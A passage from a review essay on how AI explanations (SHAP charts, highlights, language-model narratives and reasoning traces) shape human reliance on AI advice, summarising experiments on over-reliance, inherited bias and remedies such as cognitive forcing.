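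In *Imperfections of XAI*, an overlapping team also led from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) looked at whether expertise helps. They asked 136 people to name the bird in a photograph, showed them an AI's answer with an explanation, and let them answer again. Each person saw twelve birds, three for each combination of right or wrong answer and right or wrong explanation. For about half of the participants, the explanation was a sentence describing the bird. The others saw the three photographs that the model treated as most similar. A wrong sentence gave the named species a feature it doesn't have, and a wrong set of photographs included at least two birds of other species.

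The researchers used a short identification test to class 83 people as experts, who averaged 84 per cent, and 53 as non-experts, who averaged 39 per cent. Non-experts who had first given a wrong answer were 26 percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's right answer if the photographs beside it were wrong, but only 3 points less likely if the sentences were wrong. This suggests that non-experts noticed mismatched photographs but could not tell that a sentence about plumage was false. Missing the false sentences helped their scores on the day but may be worse for what they learned, since someone who doesn't notice a wrong reason has no cause to discard it.

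Experts benefited from mismatched photographs when the AI was wrong. Those who had first named the right species kept their answer 57 per cent of the time if the photographs did not match the AI's answer, but only 29 per cent of the time if all three photographs showed the species that the AI had wrongly named. A mismatched explanation can therefore be a useful warning that the AI's answer is wrong.

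*Imperfections of XAI* did not test participants without the AI afterwards, so it can't show whether experts learn wrong reasons. It also had no group that saw the AI's answers without explanations. Specialists usually know enough to contradict a false reason, but that knowledge did little to protect the clinicians who saw heatmaps of irrelevant bone.

### Mistakes that outlast the AI

The strongest evidence that people retain an AI's mistakes comes from experiments in which the AI gave no explanations. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) invented a disease that people could diagnose by eye. Each tissue sample was a square of dark and light cells, and the patient was ill if, for example, most of the cells were dark. A simulated AI labelled 50 of the 60 samples correctly. It was always wrong on samples with 40 per cent dark cells, which it labelled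 as if most of their cells were dark.

In their second experiment, with 199 people, those who saw the AI's labels misclassified 35 per cent of these samples, while those working alone misclassified 6 per cent. The researchers then switched the AI off. People who had used it still misclassified 18 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the others. The people who had used the AI were also shown samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the rule gave no answer and the AI had given no advice. They tended to label these in the direction of the AI's bias.

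In a third experiment with 197 people, half used the AI first and then worked alone, while the other half did the reverse. Those who used the AI first had an error rate of 37 per cent on the critical samples with it and 33 per cent without it, not a significant fall. Those who worked alone first had an error rate of 7 per cent, which rose to 37 per cent when they used the AI, so practising without it did not protect them. About 81 per cent of participants reported noticing that the AI made mistakes.

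Vicente and Matute consider two causes of the errors. People may need time to start paying close attention again after relying on the labels, or they may have learned a new rule from them. If attention were slow to recover, the errors should fade over successive samples. But errors persisted in the third experiment, and they also spread to evenly mixed samples. Both findings point to a learned rule.

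These results concern wrong answers, so they support the misinformation effect only by analogy. The inherited errors were also much larger than any effect in the architecture study. One likely reason is that the AI's labels directly and repeatedly taught the wrong rule for one kind of sample, whereas the labels in the architecture study were correct and counteracted the wrong reasons.

Vicente and Matute have since repeated the finding in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), which reports three more experiments with the same task. In the last experiment, with 243 people, those who had used the AI made errors on 24 per cent of the critical samples after it was turned off, compared with 6 per cent for those who had never used it. The rate was 15 per cent for a third group, who had read a general warning before using the AI that such systems can be biased and make mistakes.

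The warning made little difference while the AI was on, when the two groups that used it had error rates of 32 and 35 per cent. Its later benefit is also less certain than it appears, because although only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. In the first two experiments, warnings made no significant difference to how people labelled the evenly mixed samples.

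*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* adds support from other researchers. It reports that people who interact repeatedly with biased AI become more biased themselves, across several kinds of task and AI system. Vicente and Matute also cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively picked up the model's criteria. This is at least a hint that the effect reaches professionals at work.

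Nobody has shown how long these effects last. The architecture study took people 15 minutes on average and the later tissue experiments took about as long, so people were tested without the AI only minutes after using it. The longest relevant study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), ran for four weeks. People judged whether pieces of information were true, first alone, then in conversation with an AI, then alone again on new items. Their accuracy in the last stage fell from week to week, and fell faster than their accuracy in the first. But the AI in that study was helping people reject false claims, so the decline may show that they had stopped exercising their own judgement rather than that they had learned false reasons.

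### When a language model rewrites the explanation

The researchers in Karlsruhe had to ask for wrong reasons, but in practice these can arise unprompted, for instance when an organisation uses a language model to turn a technical explanation into readable prose.

The woman whose loan the bank refused might receive such a letter. In her SHAP values, income, job tenure and loan size counted against her, and a clean repayment record counted slightly in her favour. Suppose she reads that her income is low, that her recent change of job suggests she is an unreliable employee, and that her repayment record also raised concern. The letter leaves out the loan size, so she won't think of asking for a smaller loan. It also turns her five months in the job into a judgement of her character and reverses the effect of her repayment record. She will probably believe these errors because she knows the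 letter is right about her income, her tenure and the refusal.

Drawing on work by Serafim and colleagues, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that language models can distort a faithful explanation by over-interpreting it, leaving things out or inventing causes, and that a fluent but unfaithful account may mislead people more than no explanation would. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a wrong narrative does more harm than a wrong table of attributions because readers prefer a language model's prose to a table. The paper tested a system for explaining credit risk, built the way the literature recommends, and the system failed even a minimal check of faithfulness.

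*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) measured the errors in more detail by having several language models write accounts of SHAP explanations for unfavourable decisions and comparing each account with the SHAP values. Every model gave at least 90 per cent of the applicants' details correctly, and almost every account stated the predicted probability correctly. But the two smallest models got the direction of a feature's influence right only 71 to 76 per cent of the time, so they often presented a point in someone's favour as a point against, or the reverse. Applicants have no way to spot this error, because knowing their own income doesn't tell them whether it counted for or against them.

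The researchers read the faulty accounts and found two causes. Sometimes a model relied on its prior associations with the subject instead of the SHAP values. On one set of German credit data, GPT-4o mini named the applicant's checking account as the top factor whatever its actual rank. The checking account was less often the top factor for women, so the model was right about the top factor for 65 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men. In other accounts, nothing in the data seemed to support the refusal, and the model invented a reason.

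A developer can catch some of these errors automatically. *How good is my story?* (2024) proposes using a second language model to extract the claims from the finished text, which the developer then compares with the SHAP table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) adds a loop in which the system extracts each feature's rank, direction and value, looks for mismatches, and sends the text back for correction, for example with an instruction to change a positive influence to a negative one.

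Such a check would catch the reversed repayment record in the bank's letter. It would probably not catch the remark about an unreliable employee, because the letter could make that remark about job tenure and still give the correct rank, direction and value. *How good is my story?* partly addresses this problem by also extracting the assumptions in a text, but someone then has to judge whether those assumptions are sound.

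### How often the reasons are wrong

Participants in the architecture study saw either twelve correct explanations or twelve wrong ones. In the bird study, half of the explanations were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues point out that deployed systems give a mixture of correct and wrong explanations, and that many real explanations are partly correct, incomplete or ambiguous. They call for experiments that vary the proportion of wrong explanations.

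It isn't clear whether people would learn fewer errors if a lower proportion of the explanations were wrong. They would see fewer wrong reasons, but a long run of good ones may make them less careful. Cabitza and colleagues started with nine right answers to produce that effect, and Vicente and Matute kept the AI's errors out of the first ten samples in their first experiment.

The pattern of the errors probably matters as much as their number. If a language model makes scattered mistakes, a loan officer who reads hundreds of its letters will see many right reasons for every wrong one, and the wrong ones will contradict each other. But GPT-4o mini always made the same mistake about checking accounts. An officer who read its letters every day could reasonably conclude that checking accounts decide most refusals, and might keep deciding cases that way after the bank replaced the system.

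## Why explanations lead people to accept wrong answers

A false lesson learned from an AI's explanations may take months to do damage. The harm is more immediate when an explanation leads a user to accept a wrong answer she could have caught.

By 2020, several studies had found that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in the studies they reviewed, the AI alone did better than the people it was helping, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood the explanations. Bansal and colleagues therefore gave people an AI about as accurate as they were.

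The study recruited 1,626 crowd workers. Those who passed a screening test judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 reasoning questions of the kind used in American law school admissions. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the questions. Some people saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a sentence or two of argument for the questions.

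Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence 89 per cent, and people who also saw the words behind the answer 88 per cent. The average hardly moved because explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but, on the beer reviews and the law questions, less accurate when it was wrong.

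For the book reviews, however, explaining the answer improved accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong. Most people could get those reviews right without help, and they learned after each one whether their answer was correct, so they may have found out early that the AI was not worth following. In a sample of participants who described how they worked, 30 per cent of those judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11 per cent of those answering law questions.

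Bansal and colleagues used text classifiers that predate today's chatbots, but later studies have found over-reliance with newer systems too. In He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju's *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), 306 people judged loan applications with an AI that explained itself through either a dashboard of charts or a conversation. Both groups clearly over-relied on it, and conversations run by a language model made this worse. The researchers suspect that the explanations made people feel they understood the system.

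### Reasons as a sign of competence

Evaluating an explanation takes effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people seldom make that effort for each piece of advice. Instead, people form a general opinion of how good the AI is, and seeing an explanation improves that opinion whatever the explanation contains.

The cleanest test of whether the mere presence of an explanation leads people to accept wrong answers would use a placebo, text that looks like an explanation but contains no useful information. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites one study in which explanations raised trust regardless of their quality. But people can trust a system more without accepting more of its mistakes.

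*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing how written reasons affect decisions. In the study, 95 people (47 trained tutors and 48 crowd workers) judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, which means praising specific effort and not just saying "good job". Everyone judged 20 responses under each of five conditions: no AI, the AI's answer alone, the answer with a written reason, the answer with the relevant words highlighted, and the answer with both. GPT-4, a model OpenAI has since replaced, supplied the answers, reasons and highlights. The researchers chose the items so that GPT-4 was wrong on 4 of every 20.

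The table shows the percentage of wrong judgements. There were only two possible answers, so people who misjudged an item the AI also got wrong were agreeing with the AI.

| | AI wrong: tutors | AI wrong: crowd workers | AI right: tutors | AI right: crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6 | 53.6 | 25.1 | 22.3 |
| Answer only | 66.0 | 75.5 | 20.6 | 13.4 |
| Answer and highlights | 65.4 | 79.2 | 20.2 | 9.9 |
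| Answer and written reason | 75.0 | 79.7 | 15.6 | 11.5 |
| All three | 71.8 | 83.9 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

Most of the harm came from the AI's answer itself. Written reasons added to the harm. They significantly increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance, while highlighting had no significant effect on either. The effects of written reasons were modest, with people on average accepting about 0.25 more wrong answers and rejecting about 0.5 fewer right ones per 20 items. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

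People took about 10 to 13 seconds per item when there was any explanation, compared with 6 or 7 when there was only an answer. This suggests that they read the reasons and found them convincing, rather than treating them merely as a sign of competence. Highlights took just as long but did not have this effect, so the argument may have persuaded people, or simply the fluent prose.

The tutors resisted the AI's mistakes better than the crowd workers did. Averaged over all five arrangements, they were wrong on 66 per cent of the items the AI got wrong, compared with 74 per cent for the crowd workers. But they also rejected more good advice and were less accurate overall, at 71 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the crowd workers and 80 per cent for the AI.

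These results are weak evidence that expertise protects people from over-reliance and makes them stubborn. The tutors were no better than the crowd workers when both worked without the AI, so they seem to have been more confident in their own judgement without being more skilled at this task. They were also much younger, with an average age of 22 against 39. When the AI gave written reasons without highlights, the two groups no longer differed significantly in either kind of error.

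### Reasons that match what the user already believes

A loan officer who thinks short job tenure is risky will be reassured by a chart with a long bar for tenure. Fok and Weld argue that people take an explanation that fits their intuitions as confirmation, and that when it doesn't fit, they often find it easier to explain the difference away than to doubt the answer.

One example is a film review that opens with praise for the special effects, complains about the characters, and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI labels it positive and highlights the praise. The highlights may accurately show what the model relied on, and a reader would agree that each highlighted phrase is positive. She has to read the rest of the review to discover that the label is wrong.

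Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, call this danger "explanation confirmation bias". They gave 136 people questions about short texts, along with answers from an AI that was right half the time. Some answers came with explanations, which were either highlights (made by people or computed from the model) or text (written by people or ChatGPT). People found the human highlights more helpful than the computed ones, which suggests they judged highlights by whether these matched what a person would have marked. But the more satisfied people were with the explanations, and the more they trusted the AI, the worse they did on the questions. The computed method rated lowest for helpfulness and trust produced the highest scores.

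This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the scores did not differ significantly between types of explanation, and the link with trust is a correlation. When an AI is wrong half the time, people who distrust it have an advantage, whatever its explanations are like.

Bansal and colleagues tried to address the problem of one-sided evidence with an "adaptive" explanation. It highlighted only the evidence for the AI's answer when the AI was confident and added the evidence for the alternative when it wasn't. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. One possible reason is that the low-confidence half of the reviews contained 18 correct answers as well as 7 of the AI's 8 mistakes. Readers who had learned only to be suspicious of that half would have had to work out for themselves which answers were wrong.

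### The cost of checking

In a study by Bansal and colleagues, only 17 of about 330 people who had seen explanations said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. The researchers coded the participants' descriptions and found that 138 mentioned using the explanations and 29 said the highlights helped them skim the review.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a problem against the likely benefit of getting it right. If this is correct, people should tend to accept wrong answers when checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, and an explanation that makes checking easy enough should reduce over-reliance.

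In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. An AI named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

In the first experiment, the drawn route made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people can solve easily, or in mazes of 25 by 25. It reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50, where following the line is much faster than solving the maze alone. In the second experiment, some people got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") that they had to trace themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the line, and about as many as people who saw no explanation.

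That last result also bears on whether people see an explanation as a sign of competence. If the presence of an explanation were enough to win trust, the lists should have increased over-reliance, and they did not. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues had deliberately removed cues known to affect trust, and a list of turns does not resemble an argument.

The other experiments varied the effort and the reward. None of the 15 people who saw the route turn blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong answer, though the group was very small. In another experiment, with 114 people, over-reliance fell when the bonus for a correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In the last, 76 people put a money value on the AI's help, and they valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to read.

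These experiments show that explanations can reduce over-reliance without extra pressure on users to think. But the task was unusually favourable, because the explanation for every wrong answer contained a visible mistake. The chart for the refused loan showed a tenure of five months, and nothing in the chart itself looked wrong.

Fok and Weld propose a general theory that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the answer is correct. For a single decision, they consider it largely irrelevant whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. An unfaithful explanation is still useful if it leads the user to proof, while a faithful list of a thousand weights doesn't help the user check the answer.

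To support the theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 published tests of explanations, some of them from the same papers. In 21, the explanations did not allow verification, and people with the AI did not beat the better of the AI alone and people alone. In five, the explanations allowed verification, and people with the AI beat both. In the remaining three, which include two of the tasks set by Bansal and colleagues, people with the AI beat both with or without explanations. The split fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as verifiable, and they did so after the studies' results had been published. Predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence.

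The theory also predicts that explanations will fail in many of the places where people most want them. No explanation can prove whether a loan applicant will default next year, because the outcome depends partly on events that have not happened yet. By contrast, if an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and shows the sentence from a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can check the answer in seconds. Even in the maze, people could use a route to confirm a correct exit but not to rule out a wrong one, because a route through a wall shows only that the route is bad.

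Some of a prediction's inputs are easier to verify than the prediction itself. The loan officer cannot check the 31 per cent risk, but she can check the five months of tenure against the payslips in the folder. An explanation that linked the bar for tenure to the payslips would have made this check easy.

In the tutoring study, written reasons nearly doubled the time people spent on each item, yet over-reliance rose, so the effort of checking cannot be the only cause. People were willing to make an effort, but they had no independent way to test a plausible reason, and reading it carefully only exposed them to the argument.

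### Responsibility shifted to the machine

People tend to think more carefully about a decision when they expect to be held responsible for it. If an explanation makes the AI seem to have reasoned its way to the decision itself, the user may feel less responsible and check the answer less.

The most direct evidence for this comes from *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. About half also saw a SHAP explanation. The model was 98 per cent accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data until it was right only half the time.

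The researchers counted how often participants gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, which happened about once per person. This measure is stricter than over-reliance because it excludes cases where people were already wrong before they saw the advice. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible they held it for the outcome. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how these ratings were related to the changes of answer.

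People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent. The model splits the effect of perceived transparency on adopting false advice into three parts, measured in standard deviations:

| Route from perceived transparency to adopting false advice | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility attributed to the AI | +0.217 |
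| Total | +0.173 |

The direct effect was that people who understood the recommendation better were less likely to be misled by it, as designers hope. But they also trusted the AI more and held it more responsible, and these two effects together outweighed the benefit. The total effect on switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one was almost the same size, at +0.174, but none of the separate routes was significant.

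The experiment is better evidence that trust and responsibility go together with bad decisions than that explanations cause those decisions. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but they measured transparency, trust and responsibility in a survey after the task, so some people may have reported trusting the AI because they had just followed it. The explanations also raised perceived transparency by only about 0.19 of a standard deviation. Multiplying that by the total of 0.173 gives about 0.03, so the explanations themselves would have had a tiny effect on adopting false advice by this route. The correlation between seeing explanations and adopting false advice was 0.105, too small to be significant in a group of 200.

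Misjudging a used car in the experiment also had no real consequences, and Matschak and colleagues warn against applying the result to settings such as healthcare or auditing, where people face real risk. A bank officer who must sign each refusal may feel her responsibility more strongly, or she may be more willing to share it.

### What the remedies cost

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. Buçinca and colleagues applied this idea, known as cognitive forcing, to AI advice. Their 199 participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI helped them but misidentified this ingredient in a quarter of the pictures.

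In the ordinary version, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared at once, sometimes with a note when its confidence was low. The three forcing versions made people ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. When the AI was wrong, people accepted its choice of ingredient 64 per cent of the time in the ordinary version and 48 per cent with forcing. They found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time in the ordinary version and 27 per cent with forcing. People with no AI found it 49 per cent of the time, so forcing made up less than half of the loss in accuracy.

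Across all the pictures, however, forcing did not improve results. People found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent without it. These averages imply that people did worse with forcing when the AI was right, at roughly 67 per cent compared with 72 without it. Vasconcelos and colleagues also interpret the result as a fall in reliance on both wrong and right advice.

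People also rated the forcing versions as significantly more complex. They liked and trusted them slightly less, though these differences were not significant. Across the designs, the more people liked and trusted the system, the worse they did when it was wrong. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) had reported much the same from an earlier experiment with food pictures. People noticed the AI's errors better when it showed similar meals as examples, but they preferred explanations that listed ingredients and trusted them more. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction could easily pick the one that leads people to accept more errors.

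Forcing also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy it gave the best complete answer, with both the right ingredient and the right replacement, significantly more often with forcing. The others improved only slightly, and not significantly.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice is the simplest of the three methods and is now common in experiments, but over-reliance persists. A 2025 study by He and colleagues used this method for every loan decision and still found clear over-reliance in every group. The study had no group that saw the advice straight away, so over-reliance might have been worse without the method.

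A remedy that only makes people more sceptical can leave them like the SHAP users in the study by Labarta and colleagues, who caught most of the wrong answers but also doubted most of the right ones. Such doubt does more harm as the AI improves. Suppose training leads a loan officer to reject one recommendation in ten, with no better idea than before of which ones are wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, she rejects four right answers for every wrong one. If it is right 95% of the time, she rejects 19. More scepticism helps only if she rejects wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, and the more accurate the AI is, the more selective she has to be.

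The tutors are a real example. They accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes than the crowd workers did, but they also rejected more of its good advice. Because the AI gave four times as many good answers as bad ones, the tutors did worse overall. This is also a reason to be cautious about experiments in which the AI is right only half the time. Doubting such an AI indiscriminately doesn't lower accuracy on average, so a remedy that works in those experiments may do harm with a more accurate AI.

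Fok and Weld go further and question whether accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake. If a person is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI is right 99.999 per cent of the time, it is sensible for the person to follow the AI when unsure, even if it turns out to be wrong. They propose judging reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, rather than by the outcome. By that standard, some of what these experiments count as over-reliance was reasonable. The standard does not justify relying on the AI in cases where people would have done much better without it, as with the meals it misidentified.

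A more radical remedy is for the AI to make no recommendation and instead lay out the evidence for and against each option. The user then has no answer to accept and must make the decision. Fok and Weld count this as another form of cognitive forcing, which, like the others, is slower, takes more effort and leaves users less satisfied. Those drawbacks may be unacceptable to a bank that bought the system to process applications faster.

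## Explanations written by language models

A bank that wants to process applications faster may ask a language model for both a decision and the reasons for it. The model writes a justification that suits its answer. If it refuses an applicant who has been in her job for five months, it may say that the recent change of employer makes her income uncertain. If it approves her, it may describe the same five months as a step up in her career. Both explanations would read equally well, so the loan officer can't use the quality of the writing to tell a good decision from a bad one. With SHAP, a fault can show up as a long bar next to an irrelevant detail such as "submitted 02:14", because SHAP calculates its bars from a model's behaviour by a fixed procedure.

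A language model's explanation of its answer, like any self-explanation, may not reflect how the model reached it. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Narrative AI Advantage* that a language model produces its recommendation and its rationale by the same process of generating probable text.

Readers seem to have trouble noticing when a language model's explanation is unfaithful. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw responses one at a time rated those with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with genuine ones. Reasoning traces are not a safe alternative, because correct traces and correct answers are only loosely correlated, according to research the paper also cites. Most users don't see the trace anyway, because OpenAI,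 Google and Anthropic appear to show a summary instead.

### Exam problems that readers cannot solve

Palod and colleagues studied how these texts affect people who can't work out the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates and used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew the basic concepts but could rarely solve problems of this kind. Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose full trace can be read. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement on top of a $3 fee.

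Five groups of 25 people took part. The first saw only the answer, the second also saw R1's reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini. The fourth read a one-sided justification arguing that the answer was correct, and the fifth read arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the texts for the last two groups after R1 had answered, so those texts could match R1's actual reasoning only by coincidence.

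The paper reports two figures for each group that together show how often people accepted wrong answers. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half of the answers were right:

share of wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For the one-sided justification, recall was 75.0 per cent and precision 56.2 per cent, which gives 0.75 × 0.438 ÷ 0.562, or about 58 per cent. The table gives the results for all five groups and the share of explanations that participants said helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

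| Per cent | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61 | 53 | 54 | – |
| Reasoning trace | 76 | 55 | 60 | 57 |
| Summary of the trace | 65 | 52 | 56 | 64 |
| One-sided justification | 75 | 58 | 58 | 83 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 | 60 | 72 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. Their figures only partly support this. A text that merely persuaded would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, but the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by about 2. In another table, where the acceptance rates differ slightly, the trace made almost no difference to wrong answers (54.0 per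 cent accepted with it and 54.2 without). The one-sided justification fits their conclusion better, but it still raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by only about 5.

The paper also describes the two-sided explanation as the only one that genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who read the trace judged just as accurately, at 60.4 per cent. Readers of the trace accepted more wrong answers, while readers of both arguments rejected more right ones. "False trust", which the paper measures as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group that saw only the answer.

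All of these differences are uncertain because the sample is small. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the gap from the bare answer is about five judgements for the one-sided justification and six or seven for the two-sided explanation. Even if every judgement were independent, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 14 points between groups of this size. The real margin of error is probably wider, because each person judged four wrong answers and some people are more trusting than others. Reliably detecting a difference of six or seven points would take more than 200 people per group.

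The experiment therefore can't show that any of the explanations made people accept more wrong answers, but it can't rule out a substantial harm either. The evidence that readers of the trace accepted more right answers is stronger, though with five groups to compare, one difference of that size could still be due to chance. It is clearer that none of the explanations had a large benefit, since people were right 54 to 60 per cent of the time and random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time.

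The last column shows that plausibility and faithfulness differed sharply. Participants rated the one-sided justification most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written it afterwards. They rated the trace least helpful, although it was the only text R1 itself had generated before answering.

Participants judged answers more accurately when they found the model's trace unhelpful. When they called a trace helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly, because most of those answers were wrong. A muddled trace was a warning sign, much like the mismatched photographs that helped expert birdwatchers reject a wrong species. A company that turns its model's trace into tidy prose may be removing some of these warnings.

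### Arguments the reader can check

People can check some written arguments against material they already have. *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues that suggest how much this matters. In one, 100 people completed abstract visual patterns. Those with AI help got 54 to 61 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for those without. When the AI was wrong, people who had read a language model's explanation found the right answer 16.2 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for people who saw only the AI's estimate of how likely it was to be right.

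"The Persuasion Paradox" first reported these results. A revision in August 2026 has a more neutral title and reports that the differences in catching errors fell just short of statistical significance, with about 20 people in each group.

In a smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after also seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw the answer and stayed at about that level when they saw the explanation, but their confidence rose only with the explanation. Some of the explanations were heatmaps, so fluent prose alone can't account for the rise in confidence.

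Eighty people answered ten reasoning questions from the American law school admission test with help from a language model that was right 60 per cent of the time. Those who read the model's explanations scored highest, at 72.5 per cent, compared with 55.5 for those who read explanations by human experts, 48.5 for those who saw only the model's answer and 47.0 for those who saw the answer with a probability. They also corrected 47.5 per cent of the model's mistakes, compared with 35.0 per cent for people who saw the probability, but this is a difference of only about ten answers. Most of their advantage over that group came from questions the model got right, where the figures imply that people with explanations agreed with it 89 per cent of the time and people with probabilities only 55 per cent.

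This seems to contradict Bansal and colleagues' finding that participants did worse on the same type of question when an explanation accompanied a wrong answer. The AI systems, explanations and groups of people all differed, so it's hard to say why the results differ. SmarterArticles suggests that people can check reasons about a passage by rereading it, for example to see whether an argument confuses correlation with cause. Someone reading a written description of a visual pattern has to translate it back into shapes, and may not bother.

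Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) made checking even easier by putting the evidence on the same screen as the AI's answer. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims, including that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes per claim and chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They could also click to open two documents the AI had based its verdict on.

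One group also read an explanation of the verdict. For the windmill, the explanation was that the claim came from a misrepresented quotation, and that a turbine on a good site could, within three years, generate as much energy as it took to build. Another group read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which showed where the documents agreed with the claim or conflicted with it. A control group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

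| Per cent | Explanation of uncertainty | Explanation of verdict | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 71 | 76 | 73 |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 32 | 39 | 36 |
| Opened all the evidence | 55 | 57 | 83 |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong, but people with an explanation were much less likely to open every document. Warren and colleagues think people could often decide from the explanation, either alone or with a single document. They conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when evidence is readily available.

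This is a fair reading, but the study had no group without evidence, and only three of the 208 people never opened a document, so it can't show what the same explanations would have done on their own. People could choose "do more research" without rejecting the verdict, so a cautious participant could avoid accepting a wrong verdict without noticing that it was wrong. The researchers also edited the explanations for consistency, which a deployed system would not do.

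The AI's certainty percentage misled people more clearly than its explanations did. Warren and colleagues had balanced the claims so that the AI was wrong just as often at high certainty as at low, which made the percentage useless as a guide. Participants still used the AI's verdict 63 per cent of the time when the percentage was high and 47 per cent when it was low. The researchers had also left out the names of the documents' sources, and some participants similarly took statistics in a document as a sign that it was reliable.

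*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a large experiment on how the persuasiveness of narrative explanations affects people's decisions. People who read a narrative relied on the AI's predictions somewhat more than people who saw only the predictions, but their decisions were not substantially more accurate, however persuasive the text was. There were early signs that the most persuasive narratives made decisions worse.

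Explanations may help expert readers judge when they are likely to be right, even without making them more accurate. The trade publication DHInsights reported on an experiment in which physicians diagnosed patients with an AI's help. A language model's explanations did not make the diagnoses significantly more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did. But the physicians' confidence matched their correctness better, so they had a better idea of which diagnoses to double-check. In the pattern puzzles, explanations had raised confidence without raising accuracy. The results may differ because physicians know enough medicine to notice when an argument about a patient is weak.

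### Rejecting promising ideas

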